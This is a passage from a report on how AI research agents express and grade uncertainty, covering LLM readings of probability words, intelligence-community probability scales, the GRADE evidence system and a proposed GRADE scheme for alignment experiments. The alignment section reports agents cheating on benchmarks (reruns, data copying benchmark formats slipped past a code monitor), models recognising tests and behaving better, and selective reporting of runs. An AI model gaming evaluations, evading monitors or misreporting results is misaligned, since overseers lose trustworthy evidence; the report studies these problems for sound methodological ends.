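A research agent both writes these words and reads them in other agents' work, so how it understands them matters too. In the largest recent test, from August 2026, Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, and repeated each request ten times. The models ranged from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5. They compared the models' answers with those of the people in Mosteller and Youtz's pooled studies.

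On average, the models put the words in the same order as people did and agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most from people, and from each other, on "possible", which they put at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people.

The models also gave most of the other words slightly higher probabilities than people did. The average values of "likely" and "unlikely", which one might expect to add up to 100, add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models. When an agent writes that a failure is "unlikely", its reader may therefore infer a somewhat lower probability than the agent meant, which is dangerous in a safety claim. The gap between models and people looked about two points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues treat that difference as only suggestive.

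They then tested whether each model was consistent with itself by giving it a number, asking for a word that fitted, and asking in a separate query what number that word meant. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, which is about as good as a careful reader of Directive 203 could do from the words alone. Three small open models and GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version of its family, were off by more than 25 points.

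Asking a model to explain its answer made it more consistent across attempts but increased the differences between models. Occasionally the explanation was badly wrong. GPT-5.4 nano once concluded that "impossible" meant a 90% probability. Another model, asked about "almost certain", instead estimated the probability that someone would type the question.

These results cover only single words and one wording of the instructions. The human benchmark is also decades old, so part of the gap could reflect changes in how people use the words. The researchers gave the models no definitions of the terms. A developer could put Directive 203's table in an agent's instructions and repeat the two-way test to see whether the agent follows the table.

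Models may interpret probability words less accurately in claims they are already biased for or against. In 2024, Belem and colleagues found that seven of ten models interpreted probability words much as people do, but that whether the statement was true affected the models' answers far more than people's. The researchers also asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies, each with a finding described as "probable". Its headline said that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main cause of climate change, but when the finding was that vaccination raises the risk of autism, the headline said that the study "suggests" a "possible link".

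In that case the model's background knowledge was right, and many readers would prefer the weaker headline. But an agent that summarised other agents' findings in the same way would strengthen claims that matched its background knowledge and weaken surprising ones. The summary would omit the original grades and give no sign that they had changed. Petridis and colleagues tested the words without claims attached, so their better results for newer models don't show whether those models still have this problem.

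An older study shows how much the models have changed and how sensitive they could be to the language used. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 of 17 expressions and GPT-4, the more capable model, on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points from the human median. Its median for "we doubt" moved 40 points when the researchers switched from English to Chinese.

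They also gave GPT-4 raw data, such as the heights of 20 specimens, and asked it to choose the right word for the probability that the next specimen would be below a certain height. This is closer to what a research agent does when it describes its results in words. GPT-4 did better than chance but was far from consistent, so a model that interprets "likely" roughly correctly can still use it when the evidence doesn't support it.

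### Rare events and busy analysts

The lowest band in Directive 203 goes no lower than 1%. That is reasonable for invasions and elections, where analysts could seldom justify a smaller number, but safety claims are often about rarer events. A company that gives an agent a million tasks should expect 10,000 serious failures if the chance of failure is 1% per task, but only one if the chance is one in a million. The directive has no term for the smaller risk, and using "almost no chance" for both would make them sound the same. The UN's climate panel has a term for probabilities below 1%, but that term covers both one in a thousand and one in a million, so a write-up about rare events needs a number or a frequency.

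The number also needs supporting evidence. To rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand at the usual 95% confidence level, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use. An agent that has run 200 trials can't support that claim, however precisely it states the number.

Some practitioners object that the scale is already too fine. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst's opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, calls it "restrictive and cumbersome". The former analyst has written or edited thousands of assessments and recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. Analysts often share their views in a quick email or phone call, and the former analyst has sat through debates over "likely" or "very likely" whose outcome would have made no difference to the customer.

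This is one person's recollection, and it is hard to know what counts as using the framework. An analyst who writes "likely" has used one of the directive's terms, whether or not they had 55–80% in mind. Still, the recollection fits the longer history, since some of Kent's colleagues resisted a fixed scale and nobody interviewed for the 1977 study cited the numerical scales as a model to follow.

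The writer proposes four broader bands, including "possible" for 30–50%. That would assign odds to the word that people and models interpret least consistently. Broader bands would also worsen the problem with rare events, because a 2% risk and a 20% risk could fall under the same term.

The complaint about effort is much weaker for a research agent, which can attach a probability to every claim with almost no extra work and without first settling a debate over terms. The complaint about false precision still applies, because a reader who sees "78%" can't tell from the number whether the agent can distinguish 78% from 65%.

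## Grading a body of evidence with GRADE

Unlike Directive 203, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) has a procedure for combining the factors that affect confidence in a finding. The GRADE Working Group formed in 2000, when health organisations were grading evidence in many different ways. According to its *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations now endorse or use GRADE.

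The official guidance has since spread across many articles. In 2025, some of GRADE's developers condensed it into Core GRADE, a seven-part series in the BMJ, a medical journal, for people comparing one treatment with another. Raters choose a question, an outcome and a threshold. They give the evidence a starting level based on the type of study, then lower or raise it for stated reasons.

### Deciding what to rate

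In *Core GRADE 1* (2025), Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues ask raters to specify the population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For example, raters could grade whether steroids, compared with no steroids, reduce deaths among adults in hospital with pneumonia, because "Do steroids help with pneumonia?" is too vague to grade. They rate each important outcome separately and must include harms as well as benefits.

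Reviewers then collect the relevant studies and usually combine the results in a meta-analysis, which averages them and gives more weight to more precise studies. This produces a best estimate of the effect and a 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies.

Next, raters choose the target, the statement whose certainty they will rate. The GRADE Working Group defines certainty as how sure raters are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds, zero effect and the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change that patients would consider important. If the best estimate exceeds the minimal important difference, raters rate their certainty that the effect is important. If it falls short, they rate their certainty that the treatment has little or no effect.

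The choice of threshold can change the grade. A meta-analysis of steroids for pneumonia found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52 fewer. The whole interval shows a benefit, so its width is no reason to doubt that steroids save some lives. But if a reduction must be at least 10 deaths per 1,000 to count as important, the evidence loses a level because the interval includes smaller reductions, which would not happen with a threshold of 5.

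These thresholds are absolute numbers because relative ones can mislead. Halving a risk could mean cutting it from 40% to 20%, or only from 2% to 1%.

### The starting level

Randomised trials start at high certainty and other studies of treatments start at low. In a randomised trial, chance determines who gets the treatment, so the groups tend to be alike in other ways. Outside trials, doctors and patients choose the treatment, so the people who get it may be healthier or sicker than those who don't. Researchers can adjust for the differences they know about, but Guyatt, Wang and colleagues assume in *Core GRADE 4* (2025) that some differences always remain.

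GRADE makes an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. One study used the records of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy and found a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000 within 30 days. Bowels very rarely perforate on their own in any given month, so the study provided high-certainty evidence without a comparison group.

GRADE also has standard wording for each level. For an important benefit, it is:

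| Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | The treatment likely has an important benefit |
| Low | The treatment may have an important benefit |
| Very low | We are very uncertain about whether the treatment has a benefit |

"Likely" has no numerical range here, unlike in Directive 203.

### Five reasons for rating down

Each of the five reasons can cost the evidence one level, and some can cost two.

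Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in how researchers ran the studies pushed the results in one direction. Common flaws include letting patients know which treatment they get and losing track of participants. Raters classify each study as low or high risk, then check which group carries more weight. In a review of an antibiotic for gum disease, high-risk trials carried 85% of the weight, so the reviewers rated the evidence down.

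If there are enough low-risk trials, raters compare their results with those of the high-risk trials. For pneumonia, steroids shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days in the high-risk trials and by 1.0 day in the low-risk trials. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and didn't rate the evidence down. If the results had agreed, they would have used all the trials and still not rated the evidence down, because a flaw in a trial doesn't always distort its result.

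Inconsistency is unexplained disagreement between studies. In *Core GRADE 3* (2025), Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues use the example of 13 trials of local anaesthetic for pain after knee replacement. Twelve found less pain with the anaesthetic, so the trials consistently show that it relieves pain. But if relief has to reach 10 points on a 100-point scale to be important, only eight trials found important relief, and raters would rate down their certainty that the relief is important. They can instead grade each group separately if they predicted a reason for the disagreement in advance, such as a larger effect in older patients, and the data convincingly support it.

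Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) say that differences in patients' age or sex seldom matter much, but they are much warier of surrogate outcomes, medicine's name for proxies. For example, kidney failure disturbs the body's calcium and phosphate, which can weaken bones. If a trial measures only calcium and phosphate, Guyatt and colleagues would lower the certainty rating for a claim about fractures by two levels. If it measures bone density, which may predict fractures better, they might lower the rating by only one.

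Imprecision means there are too few data to estimate the effect closely. A review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, found 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but the confidence interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. If the threshold for an important difference is 10 deaths per 1,000, the lower dose could be either better or worse by an important amount. Guyatt and colleagues lower the certainty by two levels, which leaves it low even if the trials have no other problem.

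Dramatic results from small early trials often fail to replicate, so a narrow interval isn't always enough. When an effect looks implausibly large, raters check whether the studies together have as many patients as one properly planned trial would need. For example, if 10% of untreated patients die and a treatment prevents a quarter of those deaths, a trial needs about 2,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

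Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The US Food and Drug Administration had records of 74 antidepressant trials and judged 38 of them positive. Researchers published 37 of the positive trials. They left 22 of the other 36 unpublished and published 11 as if they were positive. Someone reading the journals would have found 48 apparently positive trials out of 51, when barely half of the full 74 were positive. Raters seldom have such records, so they look for indirect signs, such as small trials that show larger benefits than big ones, or a set of small trials all funded by the manufacturer.

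### Reasons for rating up

Evidence from studies without randomisation can also gain levels, mainly for a large effect, provided it hasn't already lost one. Raters consider adding one level if a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. Hidden differences between groups are seldom big enough to produce such effects. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which justifies raising the certainty from low to moderate.

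Another reason is that the effect grows with the dose. After prostate surgery, each extra unit of radiotherapy was associated with a 2% increase in survival without relapse. But this pattern can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, because heavier smokers also drank more coffee and smoking was the real cause.

Full GRADE has one more reason to raise the certainty rating, which Core GRADE leaves out. It applies when any remaining bias would have worked against the result. Suppose doctors gave a new drug mainly to their sickest patients, who still lived longer than the others. The difference in health between the groups can't explain the benefit and probably hides part of it.

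### A worked example

In mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve restricts the flow of blood. Doctors can widen the valve through a catheter or by open surgery, and patients want to know which leaves them with fewer symptoms of heart failure in the long run.

A review of this question found six randomised trials with 458 patients, so the evidence started with a high rating. The trials measured the area of the valve after 30 months instead of long-term symptoms, because patients with larger valve areas generally have fewer symptoms. The average difference between the groups was 0.13 square centimetres, which suggested little or no difference in symptoms.

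The reviewers took off one level for indirectness because valve area is a surrogate for symptoms, which left moderate certainty. They took off another for imprecision because the confidence interval ran from 0.09 square centimetres in favour of one procedure to 0.35 in favour of the other, which left low certainty. The trials also disagreed, so the reviewers took off a third level for inconsistency, and the final rating was very low.

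The rating applies to the claim about symptoms. For a claim about valve area alone, indirectness would no longer lower the rating, and the same six trials would probably provide low-certainty evidence.

### What the grade applies to

A GRADE rating applies to the whole body of evidence about one outcome, not to a single study. The same trials can provide high certainty about deaths but low certainty about quality of life, because a researcher who knows which treatment a patient had is unlikely to miscount deaths but may score quality of life too generously. A body of evidence that includes a well-run trial can still get a low rating, for instance because other trials contradict that trial.

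GRADE also keeps certainty separate from the strength of a recommendation, which can be strong or conditional. Besides certainty, a panel deciding what to recommend considers the size of the benefits and harms, how much patients value them and, often, cost and feasibility.

Weak evidence can therefore accompany a strong recommendation. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from COVID-19, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. The part of the virus that the antibodies attach to was different in the omicron variant, and they worked much less well against it in laboratory tests. No trials had tested them against omicron, so the WHO panel had only very indirect evidence about deaths. It still recommended strongly against using them, because they were very unlikely to work.

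### How far raters agree

Two people who follow GRADE may still reach different grades. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, asked ten students and fifteen members of the GRADE Working Group to judge the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly chance. By general impression, the members agreed no better than the students (0.27 versus 0.31). With GRADE, agreement rose to 0.72 among the members and 0.66 among the students.

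The raters had just done two training exercises. They also always used GRADE second, so part of the improvement could come from looking at the evidence twice. Adding raters increased the figures to between 0.74 and 0.84 with three or four raters. Having pairs of raters discuss the evidence and submit a joint rating didn't increase them.

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) found less agreement in *From the Trenches*, which applied GRADE to three of their own reviews with two experienced raters for each. Agreement on the overall grade was 0.44 for a review of lung infections in infants and 0.18 for one on pain after hip fractures. For the third, on shoulder injuries, the raters chose the same grade 58% of the time. Among the individual criteria, they agreed least on imprecision, at about 0.2 in all three reviews, partly because they had trouble deciding how large an effect had to be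 to matter. Core GRADE now asks raters to decide this at the start.

Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, tested GRADE on analyses that compare many treatments at once and found agreement between 0.49 and 0.70. A rival tool called CHIMERAS may do slightly better. *CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability* describes an experiment that randomly assigned raters to one of the two tools. The CHIMERAS raters agreed more, but their agreement was still only 0.54.

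### Whether high grades hold up

Raters could agree perfectly and all be wrong, so the grades also need checking against later evidence. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) did this in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*. They took 50 bodies of evidence rated high by reviewers at Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. They cut each one off at earlier points, such as after its first four trials, to make 160 partial summaries. Thirteen professional reviewers graded these using a US government agency's version of GRADE, without seeing the final results. The researchers then checked whether each early estimate matched the final one in size and statistical significance.

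In an earlier survey, people who write or use such reviews expected at least 86% of high-rated estimates to stay stable, but 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stable. They expected no more than 33% of very low-rated estimates to stay stable, but 54% did even under the strictest definition.

The grades were also poor at separating stable estimates from unstable ones. Gartlehner and colleagues found that, in pairs of one estimate that stayed stable and one that changed, the stable one had the higher grade 56% to 58% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

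The shortfall for high ratings is less certain than it looks because only 17 summaries received one. The 71% represents 12 of those summaries, and three more would have met the expectation. The result at the bottom of the scale may partly reflect the study's design, because every summary came from a body of evidence that later earned a high rating. This leaves out questions on which the evidence stayed poor or contradictory.

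A later study avoided that problem by following 150 Cochrane reviews of varying quality until their authors updated them with new data. Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues (2024), in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, counted how often the effect kept its direction and its level of statistical significance:

| Original certainty | Unchanged after the update |
|---|---|
| High | 93% |
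| Moderate | 75.6% |
| Low | 64.6% |
| Very low | 75.0% |

High-rated evidence was stable, though only 29 reviews had it. The three lower levels differed little in stability, and very low-rated evidence was about as stable as moderate-rated evidence. Stability was more clearly related to the number of serious limitations the reviewers recorded: 93% of results were unchanged with none, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. Readers may therefore learn more from the reasons listed for a grade than from the grade itself.

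Both studies measured stability, which isn't the same as truth. If every trial of a drug shares a flaw, new trials will keep confirming the wrong answer.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics say that GRADE depends on subjective judgement. Gordon Guyatt, Core GRADE's lead author, agrees and thinks it should. In a Q&A on Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page, a reviewer describes a small trial with only one event in the treatment group. Following the rules seemed to give the trial a higher grade than it deserved. Guyatt replies that if a rating conflicts with the raters' considered judgement, the rating is wrong. For this trial, Guyatt suggests taking off two or even three levels for imprecision, or looking again at bias and unpublished studies.

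In another answer, Guyatt says he would normally take off two levels for imprecision, but might take off only one if the evidence had already lost a level elsewhere and "very low" seemed too harsh. This flexibility protects raters from absurd results, but it also lets them choose the grade first and find the reasons afterwards, so the reasons are not always an independent check on the grade. Readers can still dispute the reasons because they are written down, and Mustafa and colleagues' results suggest that raters agree with each other more when they use the procedure.

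The starting levels are also controversial. Hartling and colleagues objected that GRADE starts all studies without randomisation at the same level, whether they follow two similar groups of patients for years or measure a single group before and after treatment. Guyatt and colleagues replied that even good observational studies can have hidden differences between groups, that weaker designs lose further levels for risk of bias, and that studies with large effects can gain levels. An appendix to *Core GRADE 4* offers an alternative in which studies with large effects start higher.

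*Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter responding to the BMJ series, makes the opposite complaint, that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed trials. Its main example is breast cancer screening, though the letter concedes that GRADE is not formally applied there. Raters who follow the rules can downgrade a badly designed trial to very low, so the complaint is more about careless use than about the starting level.

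Raters can also misuse statistics, most often I², the percentage of the variation between studies' results that comes from real differences rather than chance. Hartling and colleagues generally called results inconsistent if I² was above 50%. But I² depends on the size of the studies as well as on how much they disagree. If true effects vary by τ from study to study and each study has a standard error of s, I² is roughly τ² / (τ² + s²). When τ is 2 points, I² is 20% for small studies with a standard error of 4 points and 80% for larger studies with a standard error of 1 point, even though the true effects vary by the same amount.

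In the knee replacement trials, I² was about 95%, yet all but one found that the anaesthetic reduced pain. Guyatt and colleagues therefore tell raters to look first at a plot of the results and check how far apart the estimates are, whether the confidence intervals overlap, and whether the estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. Their only rule of thumb for I² is that serious inconsistency is rare when I² is below 30%.

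### Evidence from mathematical models

Researchers sometimes can't measure an outcome directly because it lies decades ahead or the experiment would be unethical. Health agencies then rely on mathematical models, such as simulations of how a disease will spread. In 2020, the GRADE Working Group extended its approach to these predictions. In *GRADE Guidelines 30*, Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues report that modellers and health scientists at a workshop agreed that the same reasons for rating evidence down and up apply.

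Raters have to judge the data and assumptions that go into a model separately from the model itself. For example, a very simple model predicts how many people a treatment will help by multiplying the treatment's relative effect by patients' risk without treatment. The prediction could be wrong because the estimate of the risk is poor, which better data would fix. But even with better data, it could be wrong because the model assumes the relative effect is the same for every patient, when it may vary.

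Brozek and colleagues recommend first describing an ideal model for the question, with the right population, treatments, outcomes and relationships between them. Doing this in advance makes it harder to settle for whatever model the available data allow. Researchers can then build a new model, use or adapt the existing model that provides the most certain predictions, or combine the results of several models. This guidance is only an outline, and it leaves to later work the detailed rules for each reason for rating certainty down.

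### Automating the ratings

GRADE takes a lot of time. In Minozzi and colleagues' study, the median time to grade one analysis, including reading the guidance, ranged from 160 to 481 minutes (about 2.7 to 8 hours).

The GRADE Working Group is developing an official tool, GRADErater, to speed this up. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled GRADE*, describe how they turned the official guidance into decision rules for each reason for rating down or up, had GRADE experts validate the rules, and built a first version. They are now evaluating the rules and the interface, and the group has not yet formally approved the tool. They plan to add generative AI later and intend the tool to support human raters, who will still oversee the ratings.

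Fixed rules should make ratings more consistent, since the same inputs will always produce the same grade, but they are harder to reconcile with Guyatt's view that considered judgement should overrule them. Guyatt is also sceptical of the existing GRADE software, which helps raters present their results but doesn't settle questions of interpretation beyond the basics, and is sometimes misleading even on those.

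Such a tool is also hard to test. If two trained people agree at a level of only 0.5 to 0.7, a tool that often disagrees with one of them could be making mistakes, or could be disagreeing no more than another trained rater would. A fairer test would compare the tool's grades with those of several independent raters, then check whether its grades or theirs better predict which results hold up.

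## Grading an alignment experiment step by step

Researchers can test a training method for an AI model much as they would a medical treatment, by applying it to one copy of the model, leaving another copy alone, and comparing how often the two misbehave. Most of GRADE's rules, which were written for medicine, therefore have a natural counterpart in alignment research. The translation below is only a proposal and has not been tested, so we don't know whether raters would agree on its grades or whether highly graded findings would hold up.

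GRADE also rates a body of evidence, usually several studies by different teams, whereas a research agent's write-up normally describes one project. A high grade for a write-up means that the project supports the claim well, even if nobody has replicated the result.

### The claim and the starting level

A rater first specifies the claim and the smallest improvement that would matter. For a training method, the people who would deploy the model should choose that threshold before they see any results. An agent that chooses it afterwards can pick one that its result already meets.

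An experiment should start at high certainty if the researchers decided which copy of the model got the training. The comparison can be even cleaner than in a randomised trial, because two copies of a model are identical until the training starts. Comparisons between existing models should start at low certainty. If one company's model lies less than another's, the reason could be any of the many differences in how the companies built them. A claim about how often one model misbehaves needs no comparison group, so it can start at high certainty, like the colonoscopy study.

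Starting at high may seem generous to AI-written work, given that reviewers recorded integrity violations in 28% of the FARS papers they read, so the grade is best treated as provisional until someone has compared the write-up with the artifacts. Starting every agent's experiment one level lower instead would penalise careful and careless work equally.

### Five reasons for rating down

| GRADE domain | Questions about an alignment experiment |
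|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Did test questions leak into the training data? Does the AI judge agree with people? Could the model tell that it was in a test? Did the agent pick this result from several? |
| Inconsistency | Does the result hold with other random seeds, other wordings of the prompts and other families of model? |
| Indirectness | How far are the benchmark, the model and the setting from the ones in the claim? |
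| Imprecision | Did the agent test enough questions, and train enough copies, to place the effect on one side of the threshold? |
| Publication bias | Do the logs contain runs that the write-up leaves out? |

**Risk of bias.** Test prompts can leak into training data by accident. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that some of their benchmark prompts were also in the public safety data they had used for training, and dropped those prompts from the test. They found the overlap by searching for shared text, which would miss subtler leaks. In the August study of automated researchers, Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In ten of these, an agent wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to get that data past the monitor that checked its code.

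Many experiments rely on an AI judge to decide whether an answer is deceptive or harmful, and a judge can be consistently wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports on 541,000 judgements by 21 models. Judges that gave the same verdict when asked again often had a severe position bias, meaning the order of the answers affected which one they preferred. Some judges' rankings also changed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks, so a judge's performance on one benchmark is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

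A model that notices it is in a test may behave better than usual. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in an AI company. When allowed to reason first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

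The direction of a bias also affects the grade. In Core GRADE, Guyatt and colleagues tell raters not to rate down for a bias that would have worked against the result. If a model deceives people even when it suspects a test, the suspicion doesn't weaken the finding that it deceives. But the same suspicion does weaken a finding that the model behaves well. It also weakens a finding that training improved the model, because the training may have taught it to recognise tests. In experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated.

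**Inconsistency.** The random seed of a training run determines, among other things, the model's initial weights and the order of its training data. To test how much the seed matters, Chang and colleagues took small models pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three seeds per dataset, and gave each model the same safety training twice, using two different seeds. They then tried thousands of jailbreak prompts on the resulting 150 models and calculated how closely the results matched for each pair of models.

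Two models that differed only in the seed of their safety training had a correlation of 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.811 with different pretraining seeds, and to 0.779 with different data as well. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. An agent that has patched one model against its worst jailbreak therefore can't assume it has found the worst jailbreak for a second model built the same way. The overall jailbreak success rate depended more on the data, but random differences between training runs still accounted for about half of the variation, with a wide margin of error. These models had at most a billion parameters, so the figures could differ for frontier models.

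Reruns can support one claim in a paper and undermine another. *DACE* (2026), a paper on safety training, reports results from one model retrained with three seeds. The main safety gains were ten to a hundred times as large as the spread between seeds. The small differences between its method and a rival in following instructions and answering harmless requests were within that spread, so the paper treats them as noise. It also states that the runs were not repeated on its two other models.

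If a method works on one model family and fails on another, raters can grade the two results separately, provided the agent predicted the difference in advance. They can do the same when results differ between prompts.

**Indirectness.** A benchmark score can be poor evidence even of performance on other benchmarks for the same failure. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and scored them on a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. On a second benchmark it closed 2.0% of the gap, and on a third it widened the gap by 11.9%. Methods that agents had optimised on several benchmarks at once did transfer to an unseen benchmark and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

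Raters use their judgement to decide how many levels to take off. They might take off one level when an agent tests a slightly smaller version of the model in the claim, and two when the benchmark, model and setting all differ from those in the claim. This is analogous to how Guyatt and colleagues treat close and distant surrogates.

**Imprecision.** The usual 95% interval accounts only for chance in which questions were in the test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes researchers who had been using this interval to compare training recipes. When they retrained a model and changed only the seed, its score varied about twice as much as the interval implied. The interval may be good enough for a claim about one trained model, but it is too narrow for a claim about the recipe, for which the agent needs to train several copies. Raters who widen the interval for this reason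 shouldn't also lower the rating for inconsistency between the same seeds.

**Publication bias.** Medical reviewers can seldom see unpublished trials, but an agent's logs can reveal its unreported runs. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) used logs to identify five candidate results in each of an AI scientist system's projects. It then tested whether the system kept choosing candidates with good test scores even when other evidence counted against them.

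Whoever reads the logs should also look for less obvious choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many, including changing the model version after seeing the first results, collecting more samples in some conditions than in others, removing outliers afterwards, and running pilots that the paper doesn't mention. Some of these belong under risk of bias, which is where Core GRADE puts a result selected from several measurements of the same thing. It reserves publication bias for results that never appear. The label matters less than making sure that one flaw isn't counted under both headings and doesn't lower the claim by two levels.

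### What could justify rating up

In GRADE, only evidence that starts with a low rating can be rated up, so in alignment research this would mostly apply to comparisons between existing models and to records of how models behave in use.

The rule for large effects transfers badly to alignment work. Hidden differences between groups of patients seldom double or halve a risk, but a shortcut on an alignment benchmark can easily produce an effect that large. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single jailbreak benchmark, the methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark and 95.2% on another, while the acceptable methods closed 28.6% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Graders who see a very large effect should therefore check for a shortcut before they raise the confidence level.

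A dose-response pattern is more promising. For two of their ten failures, Chen and colleagues took four methods from different places on the leaderboard and audited the resulting models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model improvises test conversations with another. A judge scored the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. For prompt injection, the scores fell from 7.8 for a method near the bottom to 5.6, 2.5 and finally 2.1 for the winner, so methods that did better on the benchmark also behaved better in conversation. For deception, they fell from 8.1 to 7.0 and 5.4, but rose to 5.7 for the winner. These results give some support for using the benchmarks as proxies, but not for believing that the top method is safer than an average one. A dose-response pattern can also mislead, as it did with coffee and pancreatic cancer. For example, if more training makes a model's answers shorter, the model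 will have fewer opportunities to deceive.

Evidence about mechanism isn't one of GRADE's reasons for rating up, but alignment researchers can look inside a model's decision-making in a way that doctors can't with a patient's. Suppose they find the internal activity that accompanies lying, show that the training weakens it, and show that restoring it brings the lies back. If the same activity exists in the deployed model, there is less reason to rate down for indirectness. An explanation that the agent merely proposes shouldn't count. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on errors in papers written by research agents, notes that these agents may defend mechanisms that their own data contradict.

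### A worked example: the best of 30 variants

Suppose an agent tries 30 variants of a training method meant to reduce deception. It asks each of the 30 trained models and the untrained model the same 200 questions. The untrained model gives 80 deceptive answers (40%), and the best trained model gives 56 (28%). The agent reports a drop of 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 21.

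The interval excludes zero, so a rater who didn't know about the other 29 variants would have no reason to rate down for imprecision. But the interval is correct only for a variant chosen in advance. If a model's true rate of deception is 40%, its score on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The lowest of 30 such scores is on average 2.04 standard errors below the true rate. So if none of the variants worked, the best would still appear to reduce deception by about 7 points.

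The untrained model's score is also subject to luck. Allowing for luck in both scores, testing 30 useless variants would produce an apparent drop of 12 points or more about one time in ten, while testing only one would do so less than one time in a hundred.

These figures assume that the 30 scores are independent. All the models answered the same questions, so their scores are probably somewhat correlated, which would make the inflation smaller. Random differences between training runs would make it larger. The inflation also grows slowly with the number of variants, and would be about 9 points with 150. Chen and colleagues chose the best method for each failure from roughly 150, and they say its score is biased upwards for this reason.

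Agents can also get extra attempts by running the same model again, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating in that study. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", and one lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. The agents had to describe each method in a document they couldn't change after seeing the score. This stopped them from inventing a rationale afterwards, but it doesn't reduce the role of luck in being the best of 150.

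Subtracting 7 points from 12 would overcorrect if some variants really are better than others, because the inflation would then be smaller. The simplest remedy is to test the winning variant once on questions that weren't used to choose it. Suppose the agent does this with 400 new questions, and the untrained model gives 160 deceptive answers (40%) while the trained one gives 136 (34%). The drop is now 6 points, with an interval from about −1 to 13.

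The agent should grade the fresh test alone, even though Guyatt and colleagues combine flawed and sound trials when their results broadly agree. A flaw in a medical trial may or may not have distorted the result, but choosing the best of 30 scores pushes the estimate up on average. The drops of 12 and 6 points differ by no more than chance could explain, so an agent following Core GRADE too literally might combine them. That would give a drop of about 8 points with an interval from 3 to 13, which excludes zero, and the claim would keep its high grade.

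### Two claims from the same data

Suppose that checks of the judge, the training data and the logs found no problems, and that the people who would deploy the model had decided beforehand that a 5-point drop would matter.

The first claim, "It works on this benchmark and model," starts at high. The interval includes zero, so the claim loses one level for imprecision and ends at moderate. The evidence in Guyatt and colleagues' vasculitis example lost two levels, but this claim loses only one because its interval stays well below a 5-point increase in deception.

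The agent trained the winning variant only once, so "this model" has to mean the copy it tested. Suppose retraining moved the score by about twice the usual sampling error, as in the low-resource language project. The interval for the recipe would then run from about −5 to 17, and confidence in the claim that the recipe works would fall to low. More questions would help only with the claim about this copy. The agent would need about 1,000 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 6 points.

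The conclusion also depends on the threshold. If the deployers had wanted a drop of at least 10 points, the estimate of 6 would have fallen short, and the target of the GRADE rating would have become "little or no effect". The same data would then give moderate certainty that the method has no important effect.

The second claim is "It reduces deception in deployed frontier models." It loses the same level for imprecision and two more for indirectness, which leaves it at very low. The test questions come from a benchmark, which differs from the long conversations users have about their own affairs. The agent also tested only one model, probably a small one. A developer would normally train a frontier model further after applying the method, and that training could undo the effect. A rater impressed by the transfer to larger models in Chen and colleagues' study might take off only one level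 for indirectness and settle on low. A higher grade would be hard to defend without a test on a frontier model in realistic use.

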